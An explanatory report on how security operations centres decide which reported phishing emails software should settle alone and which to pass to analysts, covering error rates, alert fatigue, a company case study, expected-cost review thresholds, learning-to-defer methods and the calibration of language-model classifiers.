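# When automated phishing decisions should pass to analysts in a security operations centre

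## How reported emails are triaged and what a handoff is

A phishing email is a fraudulent message that appears to come from a bank, a colleague or a software supplier. The attacker hopes the reader will open an attachment, type a password into a fake page or pay a fake invoice. Filters stop many of these emails before delivery, and organisations ask their employees to report the ones that get through. The reports go to a help desk or to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, judges alerts and responds to attacks. Triage is the first decision on whether to close a report, investigate it or act on it.

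*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft paper, reports that large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. Smaller numbers can also overwhelm a team. *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization* (Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea, 2021) describes the help desk of a large British university, which logged between 2 and 170 phishing calls a day in 2019. Staff aimed to finish most calls within 15 minutes. If each call took that long, 170 calls would take more than 42 hours of work. Under this workload, organisations let software decide many reports alone. A handoff passes a decision from software to a person, or from a person back to software.

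### One email, from report to reply

An employee in a finance department might receive a notice asking her to sign a document online. The branding looks right, but the link leads to an unfamiliar domain, so she presses the report button in her mail program. The button helps avoid a problem seen at the British university, where people mostly forwarded the suspicious message or pasted in part of it. This removed the header, the technical record of the servers the message had passed through, so help-desk staff had to write back for the original file and sometimes got no answer.

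Reported emails next go through automated analysis. At the company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a commercial anti-phishing appliance ran a second, more detailed analysis on every email that participants reported. In Microsoft Defender for Office 365, an email security product, a phishing report opens an automated investigation. When messages are submitted to Microsoft itself, Microsoft says it checks whether the sender passed authentication, whether a local policy let the message in, and what the links and attachments do when opened. Human graders also assess the message.

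*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, contains a broader, 19-step phishing workflow. For the finance employee's email, an agent would look up who she is and what she can access, then retrieve the other messages she received in the two days before and after it. It would check how much mail the sender has sent and to how many people, whether the domain has shown signs of phishing in the past 30 days, and whether threat feeds (shared lists of known attackers' addresses) contain the sender or the link. It would also search for everyone else who received mail from the same sender in the last seven days, which can reveal that one odd email is part of a campaign against two hundred people. These look-ups are the easiest part of the work to automate because they don't change anything in the mail system.

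The evidence leads to a verdict of malicious, not malicious or uncertain, but the verdict alone does not determine what happens next. In Microsoft's product, a verdict of "high confidence phishing" produces a recommended action, such as removing the message, which normally needs an analyst's approval. A verdict of plain "phishing" produces no pending action. Removal is a form of containment (action that limits harm), and Microsoft's rules for approving containment have changed over time. In 2024 Microsoft still required an analyst to approve every such action. By mid-2025 it let administrators choose kinds of message cluster for automatic removal, such as messages that share a malicious file, though clusters of more than 10,000 messages still needed a person's approval. A roadmap entry that Microsoft last updated in February 2026 lists an extension of automatic approval to clusters of messages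 that are merely similar. A SOC could adopt each of these settings in turn without any change in how often the verdicts are right.

The employee is also waiting for an answer. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) argues for prompt guidance that fits the message, since phishing emails often use urgent or threatening language to rush people into acting. According to Microsoft, Defender administrators can switch automatic replies on or off for each kind of verdict, and an analyst can send the employee a result without changing the verdict stored in the system. For high-confidence phishing, though, the automatic reply goes out only after a person or an automated process has dealt with the message. A slow approval therefore delays the answer about the emails for which employees need it soonest.

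Once the evidence has been gathered, a reported email requires at least four decisions: what the verdict is, whether to close the case, whether to contain the threat, and what to tell the employee. A SOC can automate any of these and leave the others to analysts. For example, software might reach the verdict and write the reply, while an analyst handles deleting messages. Or an analyst might decide that the message is phishing and have software find and delete every copy, which is a handoff from analyst to software.

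Human teams also pass cases in both directions, and their habits show what a rule has to handle. The university's help desk checked whether a reported email came from a university account, how many people had reported it, whether other teams already knew about it, and whether the header was present. The mail relay team sent back cases it had already handled. In one month, Althobaiti and colleagues counted 21 phishing campaigns with at least two reports and 40 emails that only one person had reported. Under its usual practice, the help desk would have passed on the 21 and closed the 40. On another occasion, though, a staff member received a single report of an email impersonating a head of department and found it unusually convincing. They traced the sender, discovered about a hundred recipients and immediately escalated the case, which software that only counted reports would have closed.

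### Counting the errors

If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, the base rate, meaning the share of reported emails that are malicious, is 12%. This figure is based on a sample of 93 emails that Bono drew at random from those Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders found 11 malicious. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%) and comes from one company, so 12% is only a convenient round figure.

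Software now judges all 1,000, flags 120 as malicious and closes the other 880.

| | Software flags it | Software closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 96 | 24 (misses) | 120 |
| Harmless | 24 (false alarms) | 856 | 880 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of "malicious" verdicts that are correct, here 96 out of 120, or 0.8. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the software identifies, also 96 out of 120, or 0.8. A miss is a malicious email judged not malicious, and a false alarm is a harmless email judged malicious. There are 24 of each only because precision and recall are equal. Bono says 0.8 for both is close to Microsoft's internal measurements of its triage agent, so the figure comes from the vendor, though it does not make the product look especially good.

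The software is right about 952 emails in 1,000, an accuracy of 95.2%. A program that closed every report unread would still score 88%, because it would be right about all 880 harmless emails while missing all 120 attacks. When most reports are harmless, accuracy mostly measures how well a system recognises harmless mail. *CT0* (2026), which tests a model built for security work, avoids this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless emails. One version of the model labelled all 1,000 test emails safe, and its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than random guessing.

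Even when two methods have nearly the same balanced accuracy, a SOC may have to choose between missing more attacks and raising more false alarms. In the same test, a simple check of domains and hosting scored 91.8% and the best version of the model scored 92.9%. The simple check caught 83.8% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless mail, while the model caught 92.6% and wrongly flagged 6.8%. If those rates held for the 1,000 reports here, the model would catch about ten more attacks and raise about 58 more false alarms. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

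A miss does far more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time or, if software acts on it alone, deletes legitimate mail. A miss leaves a live attack in one or more mailboxes, and if the reply is automatic, the employee who was rightly suspicious is told that no threat was found. Bono's trial awarded analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, to reflect the greater harm of misses. The experimenter chose this ratio as an incentive, and it does not measure actual losses.

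Precision depends on the mail as well as the software. People at the British university once reported a legitimate internal email as phishing in large numbers. Suppose a similar event lowers the base rate from 12% to 1%, while the software still catches 80% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless ones, as in the table. Among 1,000 reports, it now catches 8 attacks and raises 27 false alarms, so its precision falls from 0.8 to 0.23. Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. It means that a SOC cannot rely on a supplier's precision figure if the supplier's customers receive different mail.

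Calibration is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the 880 closed emails, 856 are harmless, or 97.3%. If the software's confidence in those verdicts was about 97%, it was well calibrated on average, and a SOC could predict about two dozen misses, though not which emails they were. If its confidence was 99.9%, the SOC would expect about one miss rather than the actual 24.

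### Alert volume and analyst fatigue

Most research on workload concerns security alerts other than reported emails. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* covers 163 papers published between 2012 and 2024 and finds few on phishing incident response. This is partly because researchers have limited access to SOCs. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites non-disclosure agreements, liability concerns and operational secrecy as obstacles to research inside them.

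The best count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, for which Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of network alerts, 115 million in all, from the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, though from 2020 an automatic router dealt with some of them. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, which are alerts that fired correctly on activity the organisation had good reason to allow. Analysts had already described this pattern in *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues. Vendor figures are lower. According to SC Media, the security firm Arctic Wolf put false alarms at 71% of the alerts its customers received in the year to April 2025.

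The Illinois figures come from one unusually open research network and do not transfer to reported email, where an employee has already done some screening and the base rate may be a thousand times higher. They do show, however, that any triage rule is limited to attacks that raise an alert. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so no handoff would have helped with those.

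The effect of such volumes on analysts is usually called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three quantities: the rate of false positives, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming for high severity scores, which leaves gaps that a careful attacker can exploit.

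How much fatigue harms detection is less certain than is often assumed. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had 52 volunteers, mostly not professionals, judge simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% for the other. The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first. The fall in precision is mostly due to the base rate, because people who made errors at exactly the first group's rates would have scored between 0.3 and 0.4 on the second group's alerts. Average correctness was about 75% in both groups, and the share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly. The extra time is the more reliable finding, but an hour in a computer room cannot reproduce the effects of months of night shifts. There is some evidence of a worse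 effect for email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people detect a smaller share of malicious emails as these become rarer, though the effect appeared when 99% of the mail was harmless.

Practitioners disagree about how serious a problem false positives are. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute burnout partly to false positives, and one by Kokulu and colleagues whose interviewees did not consider them a main concern. Its own interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations found that concern is shifting towards missed attacks, as staff delegate more to language models and check less. Self-reports may also understate the strain, since *Cyber Exodus* cites a survey in which 60% of practitioners were unlikely to tell management about stress or burnout. Some of the load can be reduced without any handoff, by redesigning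 detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) traces much unnecessary work to poorly designed rules, such as those that fire repeatedly on the same event or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and shows that a SOC can cut this work by redesigning them without losing coverage.

### Possible grounds for a handoff

Five criteria recur in proposals for dividing the remaining work. Under a confidence criterion, software decides the cases where its confidence is very high and passes on the rest, so safety depends on how well that confidence is calibrated. Under an expected-cost criterion, a case goes to an analyst when the likely loss from an automatic error exceeds the cost of the analyst's time, a comparison that a short formula can make exact. Under a capacity criterion, analysts work down a ranked list until their available hours run out. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate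 Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for security alerts in general. A consequence criterion reserves for people any action that is hard to undo or affects many users, however confident the software is. Microsoft's limit of 10,000 messages is an example. A novelty criterion sends people the cases that resemble few the system has handled before, on the hypothesis that rare types of alert carry more risk, which Uetz and colleagues also test.

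## A company that sent analysts only the emails its filter could not decide

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich, analyses 15 months of data from a large company, from July 2019 to October 2020. It is one of the few public records of something like the confidence criterion being used on reported email.

The company employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. It picked 14,733 of them at random for an experiment, and gave these participants and 6,300 other employees a reporting button in Outlook. Each participant received eight simulated phishing emails at random times. Five linked to a fake website, and three had an attachment that prompted the reader to enable macros, small programs inside an Office file that can install malware. All eight imitated mass campaigns, such as password notices and parcel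 deliveries. The company also planned a ninth, in which a fraudster posed as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused confusion among staff. The study therefore has no results for this kind of fraud, which often involves no link or attachment.

### Two filters and a dashboard

The company's ordinary filter checked mail before delivery. When an employee pressed the button, the email went to a second filter, the commercial appliance mentioned earlier, which could run slower checks, such as following links. The company had also tuned it to flag emails more aggressively. This makes sense for reported mail because an employee has already found the email suspicious, so it is more likely to be malicious, and a false alarm at this stage doesn't delay anyone's mail.

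The second filter's verdicts appeared on a dashboard, where IT staff could confirm or overturn them. Lain and colleagues don't state what prompted staff to review a case. They describe the filter's main job as screening out clearly benign emails and minor threats such as spam, which suggests that staff handled the emails the filter could not decide.

People did not decide every malicious case. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not simulations. (The paper's other totals imply 7,441, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Of the 7,191, 3,531 were benign and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves 1,289, or 18%, as malicious. People decided only 689 cases, so even if all of them were malicious, the filter must have settled at least 600 malicious emails alone. Staff were therefore not checking every "malicious" verdict, which the resolve-benign protocol, examined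 in a later section, would require them to do.

The 689 cases are just under 10% of the reports, or about 1.5 a day. If each took the 15 minutes that the British university's help desk aimed for, staff would have spent about 23 minutes a day on them. Without the filter, they would have faced about 16 reports a day, or four hours of work. Even that volume was low, since the company's 21,000 users each reported a real email about once every three and a half years on average. Some periods may have been busier than average. Lain and colleagues count 918 reports of real phishing in the last five months. If that count and the 1,289 use the same definition, malicious reports arrived about five times as fast in those months as in the previous ten.

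Software can also deliver a doubtful email with a warning and let the recipient decide. The company tested this with simulated phishing emails. Participants who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros. An equal-sized group who saw a short warning took 998, and a third group, whose warning listed the reasons for suspicion, took 893. The results for the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. The effect of warnings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the company put them only on simulated phishing and participants could have learned that the warnings were always right.

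Training gave employees no such protection. The half of the participants whom the company sent to a training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, while the other half took 2,155. In a follow-up questionnaire, 40% of those who remembered the page chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. A SOC can't assume that recipients will catch the phishing emails its filter misses.

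### Employees as detectors

Speed is a large part of the case for relying on employees, because many phishing campaigns are short. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, the company would very probably have a report within five minutes. This looks slightly optimistic. Participants reported 9.4% of the simulated emails, so 100 recipients would send about nine reports. If people act independently, the chance that at least one report arrives is about 61% within five minutes and at least 96% within half an hour. The study timed the reports but not the reviews, so it doesn't show how long an undecided email stayed in other people's mailboxes while awaiting review.

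The paper reports that 68% of employees' reports were accurate, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. The raw counts come to about 68% only if they include the 11,035 reports of simulated emails, which are all correct by definition. Of the real emails reported, 18% were malicious, or 51% counting spam. That 18% base rate is well above the roughly 12% in Bono's sample from Microsoft. Lain and colleagues argue that employees can safely report whenever they are in doubt, because the filter checks each email first. This filtering keeps the workload down, but it also makes the outcome depend more on verdicts nobody reviews.

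Office staff who used computers for varied work reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails they received, compared with 7.6% for employees who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop workers at a till. The second group was also the most likely to fall for the simulations. A rule that waits for several reports before involving an analyst would therefore be slowest for attacks on the people who are easiest to deceive.

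The reporting form had a box to tick for anyone who had already opened the link or attachment. Among participants who did not get the training page, only 6% of those who fell for a simulation reported it immediately, but nearly all of those immediate reports had the box ticked. A SOC could send reports with the box ticked straight to an analyst, since the attacker may already have a password. Some of these reports would not be urgent, because 13% of the reports of simulated emails came from people who ticked the box without opening anything.

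Reporting did not decline over the 15 months. The work was spread across many people. Of the 14,733 participants, 4,260 reported at least one email, and 90% of those reported six or fewer. Participants who were told when they had caught a phishing email reported more than those who heard back only about their mistakes. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers formed the groups, because they excluded from the first group anyone who had reported only legitimate mail. About 60% of the reported emails were simulations, so the steady rate may depend on regular exercises.

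The best evidence for employee reporting is the real phishing it uncovered. Lain and colleagues searched incoming mail for messages resembling those reported in the last five months, and found 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails, and another 1,534 emails with malware attached. The campaigns averaged about 114 emails each, so a single correct report could expose many others. The paper does not show that the company removed these emails in time.

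### Errors among the decisions nobody reviewed

Staff overturned the filter's verdict in 50 of the 689 cases, or 7%. This figure leaves out the 6,502 decisions that the filter made alone, so it isn't the filter's overall error rate. To infer from it that the filter is nearly perfect on easy cases, one must assume that staff saw the hardest cases and that most of the filter's mistakes were in cases where its confidence was low. The paper doesn't explain how staff chose their cases. A new kind of attack can also pass every check and get a confident "not malicious" verdict, which gives staff no reason to look at it.

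If the filter was wrong as often in the unreviewed cases as in the reviewed ones, it made about 470 further errors. If it was wrong in one unreviewed case in a thousand, it made six or seven. The published data fit either figure. They also don't show how many of the 50 corrections were for missed phishing emails and how many were for false alarms.

The score for employees' accuracy has the same weakness. The researchers judged each report against the filter's verdict, or against the corrected verdict where staff had changed it. When an employee reported a real attack, the filter wrongly called it harmless and staff did not correct it, the study counted the report as the employee's mistake, and the employee got a reply saying so.

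The company recorded the filter's verdict on every reported email, including the 11,035 reports of simulated phishing emails. The share of these that the filter classified as malicious would have given an estimate of its recall, though only for the eight templates used, and only if nobody had set the filter to recognise the simulations. The paper doesn't give this share.

A random audit would have been better. If staff had read 300 randomly chosen unreviewed emails and found no errors, they could have been 95% confident that the filter was wrong in less than about 1% of such cases, or 65 emails. At 15 minutes per email, the audit would have taken 75 hours, or only about ten minutes a day over the study. It would also have supplied some of the missing labels for closed cases, whose absence is a problem for the learning systems discussed later.

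### Changes since 2020

The experiment ended two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the emails companies receive have changed since then. The share of cases this filter left to analysts is therefore a poor guide to how many cases software built on current language models could decide.

Reporting volumes are probably higher now. The company's 7,191 reports averaged about 110 a week, at the low end of the hundreds or thousands that Bono gives for large enterprises in 2025. At 1,000 reports a week, with the same share passed to people, staff would review 96 cases a week, which would take 24 hours at 15 minutes each. Reporting by the British public has also grown. The National Cyber Security Centre's public reporting service, launched in 2020, had received just over 10 million emails by March 2022, according to IT Security Guru's *76,000 scams taken down through email reporting* (2022).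 By June 2026 the total was 55.7 million, according to Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026). The monthly average rose from roughly 0.4 million to 0.9 million between the two periods, though publicity for the service may explain much of the increase. Training may also raise volume even if the number of attacks stays the same. Verizon's 2025 breach report, as quoted by DomainTools, found that recently trained users reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%.

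Attackers can also now produce convincing emails cheaply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that a language model had produced without human help. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for a control group's emails. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university that found a similar result for emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation.

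Real attackers seem to make limited use of this ability so far. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared model-written emails with 3,937 real ones from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports. The real emails were all classified as spear phishing (phishing aimed at particular people), but they scored 8.6% for personalisation, while the model-written ones scored 75–92%. The comparison may understate the threat, because people are less likely to report a well-tailored email.

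There is firmer evidence of a change that affects the second filter's main extra check, which is following links. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. The check is still useful, since 73% of these emails asked the recipient to visit a link. But among fake invoices, the share asking for contact outside email, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Attackers often put these invoices in PDFs, and emails with PDFs tend to have much shorter messages. A filter like the company's would have no link to follow in such an email and little text to examine. If its verdict is "uncertain", an analyst gets another case to review, but if it is "not malicious", the software closes the report and may tell the employee that the invoice is genuine.

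## How error costs and limited analyst hours set the handoff threshold

Staff at the logistics company saw the emails that its filter could not decide on, but Lain and colleagues give no figure for how doubtful an email had to be to reach them. An SOC can calculate such a threshold with the expected-cost criterion once it has assigned a cost to each possible decision.

### The review band

Let p be the probability that a reported email is malicious, given the information available to the software. Missing a malicious email costs M, removing a harmless one costs F, and a review uses analyst time worth R. Analysts also make mistakes, so let s be the share of malicious emails they recognise and t the share of harmless emails they clear.

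| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Close automatically | p·M |
| Remove automatically | (1−p)·F |
| Give to an analyst | R + p(1−s)M + (1−p)(1−t)F |

Closing does harm only if the email is malicious, and removal only if it is harmless. A review always costs the analyst's time, and to this the formula adds the attacks the analyst overlooks and the harmless mail the analyst removes. Setting the cost of a review equal to the cost of each automatic decision, and solving for p, gives the edges of the review band:

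- lower edge = (R + (1−t)F) / (sM + (1−t)F)
- upper edge = (tF − R) / ((1−s)M + tF)

Below the lower edge, closing is cheapest. Above the upper edge, removal is.

In an invented example, M = 1,000, F = 50, R = 1, s = 0.8 and t = 0.65. If R stands for 15 minutes of work, a miss costs as much as 250 hours of analysts' work and a false alarm as much as 12.5 hours. Fifteen minutes was the British help desk's target, and *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024) gives it as an example of an analyst's time budget per alert. The band for review runs from about a 2.3% to a 13.5% chance that an email is malicious. An email with a 5% chance costs 50 to close, 47.5 to remove and 27.6 to review, so it should go to an analyst. At 1%, closing costs less than a review (10 against about 20), and at 50%, removal does (25 against about 110).

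Analyst review is worth most where closing and removing an email have the same expected cost, at p = F/(M+F). In this example that is 4.8%, far below 50%, because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. An email scored at 50% should not go to an analyst, even though it is the hardest to classify. A SOC that passed on everything scored between 40% and 60% would spend its analysts' time on the wrong emails.

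The band is sensitive to every input:

| Inputs | Review band |
|---|---|
| M = 1,000, F = 50, R = 1, s = 0.8, t = 0.65 | 2.3% to 13.5% |
| R raised to 10 | 3.4% to 9.7% |
| t raised to 0.95 | 0.4% to 18.8% |
| M lowered to 200 | 10.4% to 43.4% |
| F lowered to 5 | 0.3% to 1.1% |
| s and t both raised to 1 | 0.1% to 98% |

Analysts' accuracy on harmless mail matters so much because most emails in the band are harmless, and at t = 0.65 analysts wrongly remove 35% of the harmless ones. The band disappears once the review cost R exceeds (s+t−1)·MF/(M+F), which is about 21 here. If s and t add to 1, analysts do no better than chance, and no review is worth its cost, however small.

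M is probably the hardest input to estimate, whereas a SOC can measure s and t directly, as in Bono's trial. Setting M to 200 gives the four-to-one ratio that Bono used to reward analysts and moves most of the band above the original band. Two SOCs with identical software could therefore be right to send their analysts quite different emails.

Of the 1,000 reports in the first section, the software closed 880, of which 2.7% were malicious, and flagged 120, of which 80% were malicious. Under the invented costs, closing the 880 costs 24,000. Having analysts review them costs about 20,700, which saves a modest 3,300 but takes 220 hours. At R = 10, reviewing them would cost about 28,600, so the software should close them. Removing the 120 flagged emails automatically costs 1,200. Having analysts confirm them first costs about 19,700, because analysts who overlook a fifth of attacks would leave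 19 of the 96 malicious emails in people's mailboxes.

Many SOCs do the opposite, and have analysts confirm "malicious" verdicts while software closes the rest. This would be justified under the formula if a wrongly removed email cost more than about 1,240, or if analysts recognised 99% of attacks and cleared 95% of harmless mail. Analysts may come close to that accuracy on flagged mail when they can see the software's evidence, but the example assumes the same accuracy on every email. Policy may also forbid automatic removal, in which case the band has no upper edge and everything above 2.3% goes to an analyst. This is the resolve-benign protocol with an explicit threshold.

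### What an analyst's hour is worth

The review cost R includes wages and the cost of leaving another email to the software. If a team has time for only 100 reviews today, each email it reads takes the place of another it could have read. A SOC can find the right value of R by raising it until the number of emails in the band sent to analysts matches the number they can read.

The emails that stay in the band are those for which a review saves most, which are not always those most likely to be malicious. A list ranked by probability of malice would put an email at 50% above one at 5%, even though, with the invented costs, reviewing the 50% email loses about 85 and reviewing the 5% email saves about 20. Ranking by probability is correct only where software may close emails but never remove them, because the saving from a review then rises steadily with the probability of malice.

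The right R also changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) proves that the best threshold depends on the queue's length when cases wait for experts. Each new case adds to the wait, so the benefit of expert review has to outweigh both the expert's time and the extra delay. Suppose analysts finish one email every 15 minutes and each 15 minutes of waiting costs 0.5. An email that joins behind 17 others waits four and a half hours for its result, which adds 9 to its review cost and raises R from 1 to 10.

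Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematical and medical questions answered by language models, and assumed that experts are always right. They also applied the same penalty for waiting to every case, which suits phishing badly because delaying a harmless email often does little harm, while a malicious one may also be in other people's mailboxes.

Long queues may also make analysts less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a deferral method that treats human accuracy as changing with the work a person has already done and sets lower and upper limits on that work. In the example, if s and t each fell by 0.1 over a shift, the band would run from 3.3% to 8.1%, which is narrower than after a tenfold rise in R.

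### From the reject option to learning to defer

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) trace the idea of leaving doubtful cases to a person back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which grew out of work on optical character recognition. Chow's reject option lets a classifier decline a case, at a fixed cost, instead of assigning one of its two labels. If every error costs the same, the classifier should decline a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

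When s and t are both 1, the review band becomes a version of Chow's rule with unequal error costs. In the example, the band then covers almost everything, from 0.1% to 98%. A SOC that applied the reject option without allowing for analysts' mistakes would send them far too much mail.

A system defers when it leaves a case to a person, and learning to defer is a family of methods that also estimate how well the person would do. Two emails might each have a 10% chance of being malicious. One contains an invoice that an analyst can check against the purchase records. The other links to a page that has since gone offline, so the analyst has no more evidence than the software. The reject option treats the two emails alike, whereas a system that has learned to defer would send the analyst only the one with the invoice.

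Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, training the classifier and the deferral rule together for one model and one person. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues argue that most later methods are hard to use in practice because they need every person's decision on every training case, treat all errors as equally costly and ignore how many cases a person can handle. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that more recent methods include workload limits but still mostly learn from a fixed set of past data. A later section covers systems that keep updating from analysts' feedback.

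### How DeCCaF assigns cases

Alves and colleagues, who work mainly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system called DeCCaF to meet those objections. It has three parts.

The classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. During training, an error on a fraudulent case counts for more than an error on a legitimate one, in proportion to what each type of error costs.

A model of human error then estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. It is trained on past decisions, using the details of each case and the identity of the analyst who handled it. It needs only one decision per case, which is what an organisation's records would normally contain. A single model covers the whole team, so data on one analyst's mistakes can improve the estimates for a colleague with few recorded decisions.

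The assignment step takes a batch of cases, such as one day's, and the number each analyst can handle. For every case, it lists the estimated chance of a correct result if the software accepts it, if the software rejects it, or if a given analyst decides. An optimisation program then searches for the assignments with the highest total of these estimates that keep every analyst within their limit.

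Choosing which emails to hand to analysts across a whole batch can give a different answer from choosing case by case. Suppose an analyst has time for one of two emails. On the first, the software has a 60% chance of being right and the analyst 90%. On the second, the figures are 85% and 95%. The analyst should take the first email, where the gain is 30 percentage points rather than 10, even though the analyst is more likely to be right about the second.

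DeCCaF trains its classifier separately from the part that decides when to defer. Alves and colleagues argue that a jointly trained classifier becomes weak on the kinds of case it usually passes on, which is dangerous when staff are away and the software has to decide those cases itself. In a SOC, the software could have to do this every night.

The test used alerts about possible fraud in bank-account applications. The data came from a public set of a million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. The six scenarios differed in alert volume and in the relative costs of false alarms and misses. In two of them a false alarm cost 5.7% as much as a miss, close to the 5% in the example above. A team of nine synthetic analysts and the classifier shared the alerts in roughly equal parts.

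DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, according to the paper's abstract. Averaging the reductions in its results table gives a similar 8.8% against a rival learning-to-defer method, about 13% against random assignment and about 25% against the classifier alone. The gain varied widely between scenarios. In the scenario with fewer alerts and the lowest false-alarm cost, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the test runs, too few to rule out luck. At that false-alarm cost, the model of human error ranked analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would have.

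The simulated analysts are the main weakness of the test. The researchers created each one by flipping correct labels with a probability calculated from the application's details and the alert model's score. In one scenario these analysts caught about 83% of fraud and cleared about 72% of legitimate applications, which is a believable level of skill. But they never tired, learned or asked a colleague, and their errors followed a regular pattern that a model had a fair chance of learning, while real analysts' errors may not follow such a pattern.

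The test also limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts, although software has no such limit in practice. It therefore measures how well DeCCaF matches cases to people, but gives little indication of how many cases need a person. Alves and colleagues note that always giving the best analyst the hardest cases also creates a problem for managers, because that analyst's error rate will look worse. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining.

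### Why reviewing everything reduced detection

In a simulation reported in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026), the detection rate fell when analysts reviewed more alerts. The alerts came from three simulated detectors, which monitored a network, its computers and its industrial equipment. Together the detectors flagged 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. The simulated analysts recognised 90% of the attacks they reviewed and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms. When they reviewed all the alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate fell from 97.1% to 88.5%.

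Both changes occur because the model picks alerts for review at random and acts on all the others automatically. A review can therefore only cancel an action that would otherwise have happened. Analysts cancel 95% of false alarms but also 10% of real detections, and they cannot find attacks that the detectors missed. Reviewing every alert gives a detection rate of 0.984 × 0.9, or 0.885.

If the system instead closed every unread alert, the detection rate on the same figures would be about 0.11 when analysts review 12% of alerts and 0.89 when they review all of them. The effect of hiring more analysts therefore depends on what happens to the alerts they don't reach.

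Full review can be the better policy even when it detects fewer attacks. In this simulation, 20 of every 1,000 events are attacks. Per 1,000 events, full review misses about 1.7 more attacks than reviewing 12% of alerts, but prevents about 117 false alarms. If a miss costs 1,000 (M), a false alarm 50 (F) and a review 1 (R), full review costs about 2,800 and reviewing 12% of alerts costs about 6,800. Reviewing few alerts costs less only when a miss costs more than about 3,300.

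In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, detection and false alarms both change in a straight line with the share of alerts reviewed. With fixed costs, the share with the lowest total cost is therefore either zero or as much as the team can manage, although they conclude that it lies somewhere in between. An intermediate share becomes best once analysts stop choosing alerts at random and take those where a review saves most, as with the review band. They themselves expect that reviewing alerts in order of score would generally do better.

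### Whether confidence scores are accurate enough

The band in the example is 11 percentage points wide and lies close to zero, so the rule needs accurate estimates of small probabilities. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups by stated probability, compare each group's average prediction with its actual share of malicious messages, and average the gaps.

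*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) reports this average error for four current systems on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. The error was 0.16 for both NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Jev 1.13, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a decision and a confidence value instead of text. It was 0.18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.22 for Llama 4 Maverick. All four errors are larger than the width of the whole band.

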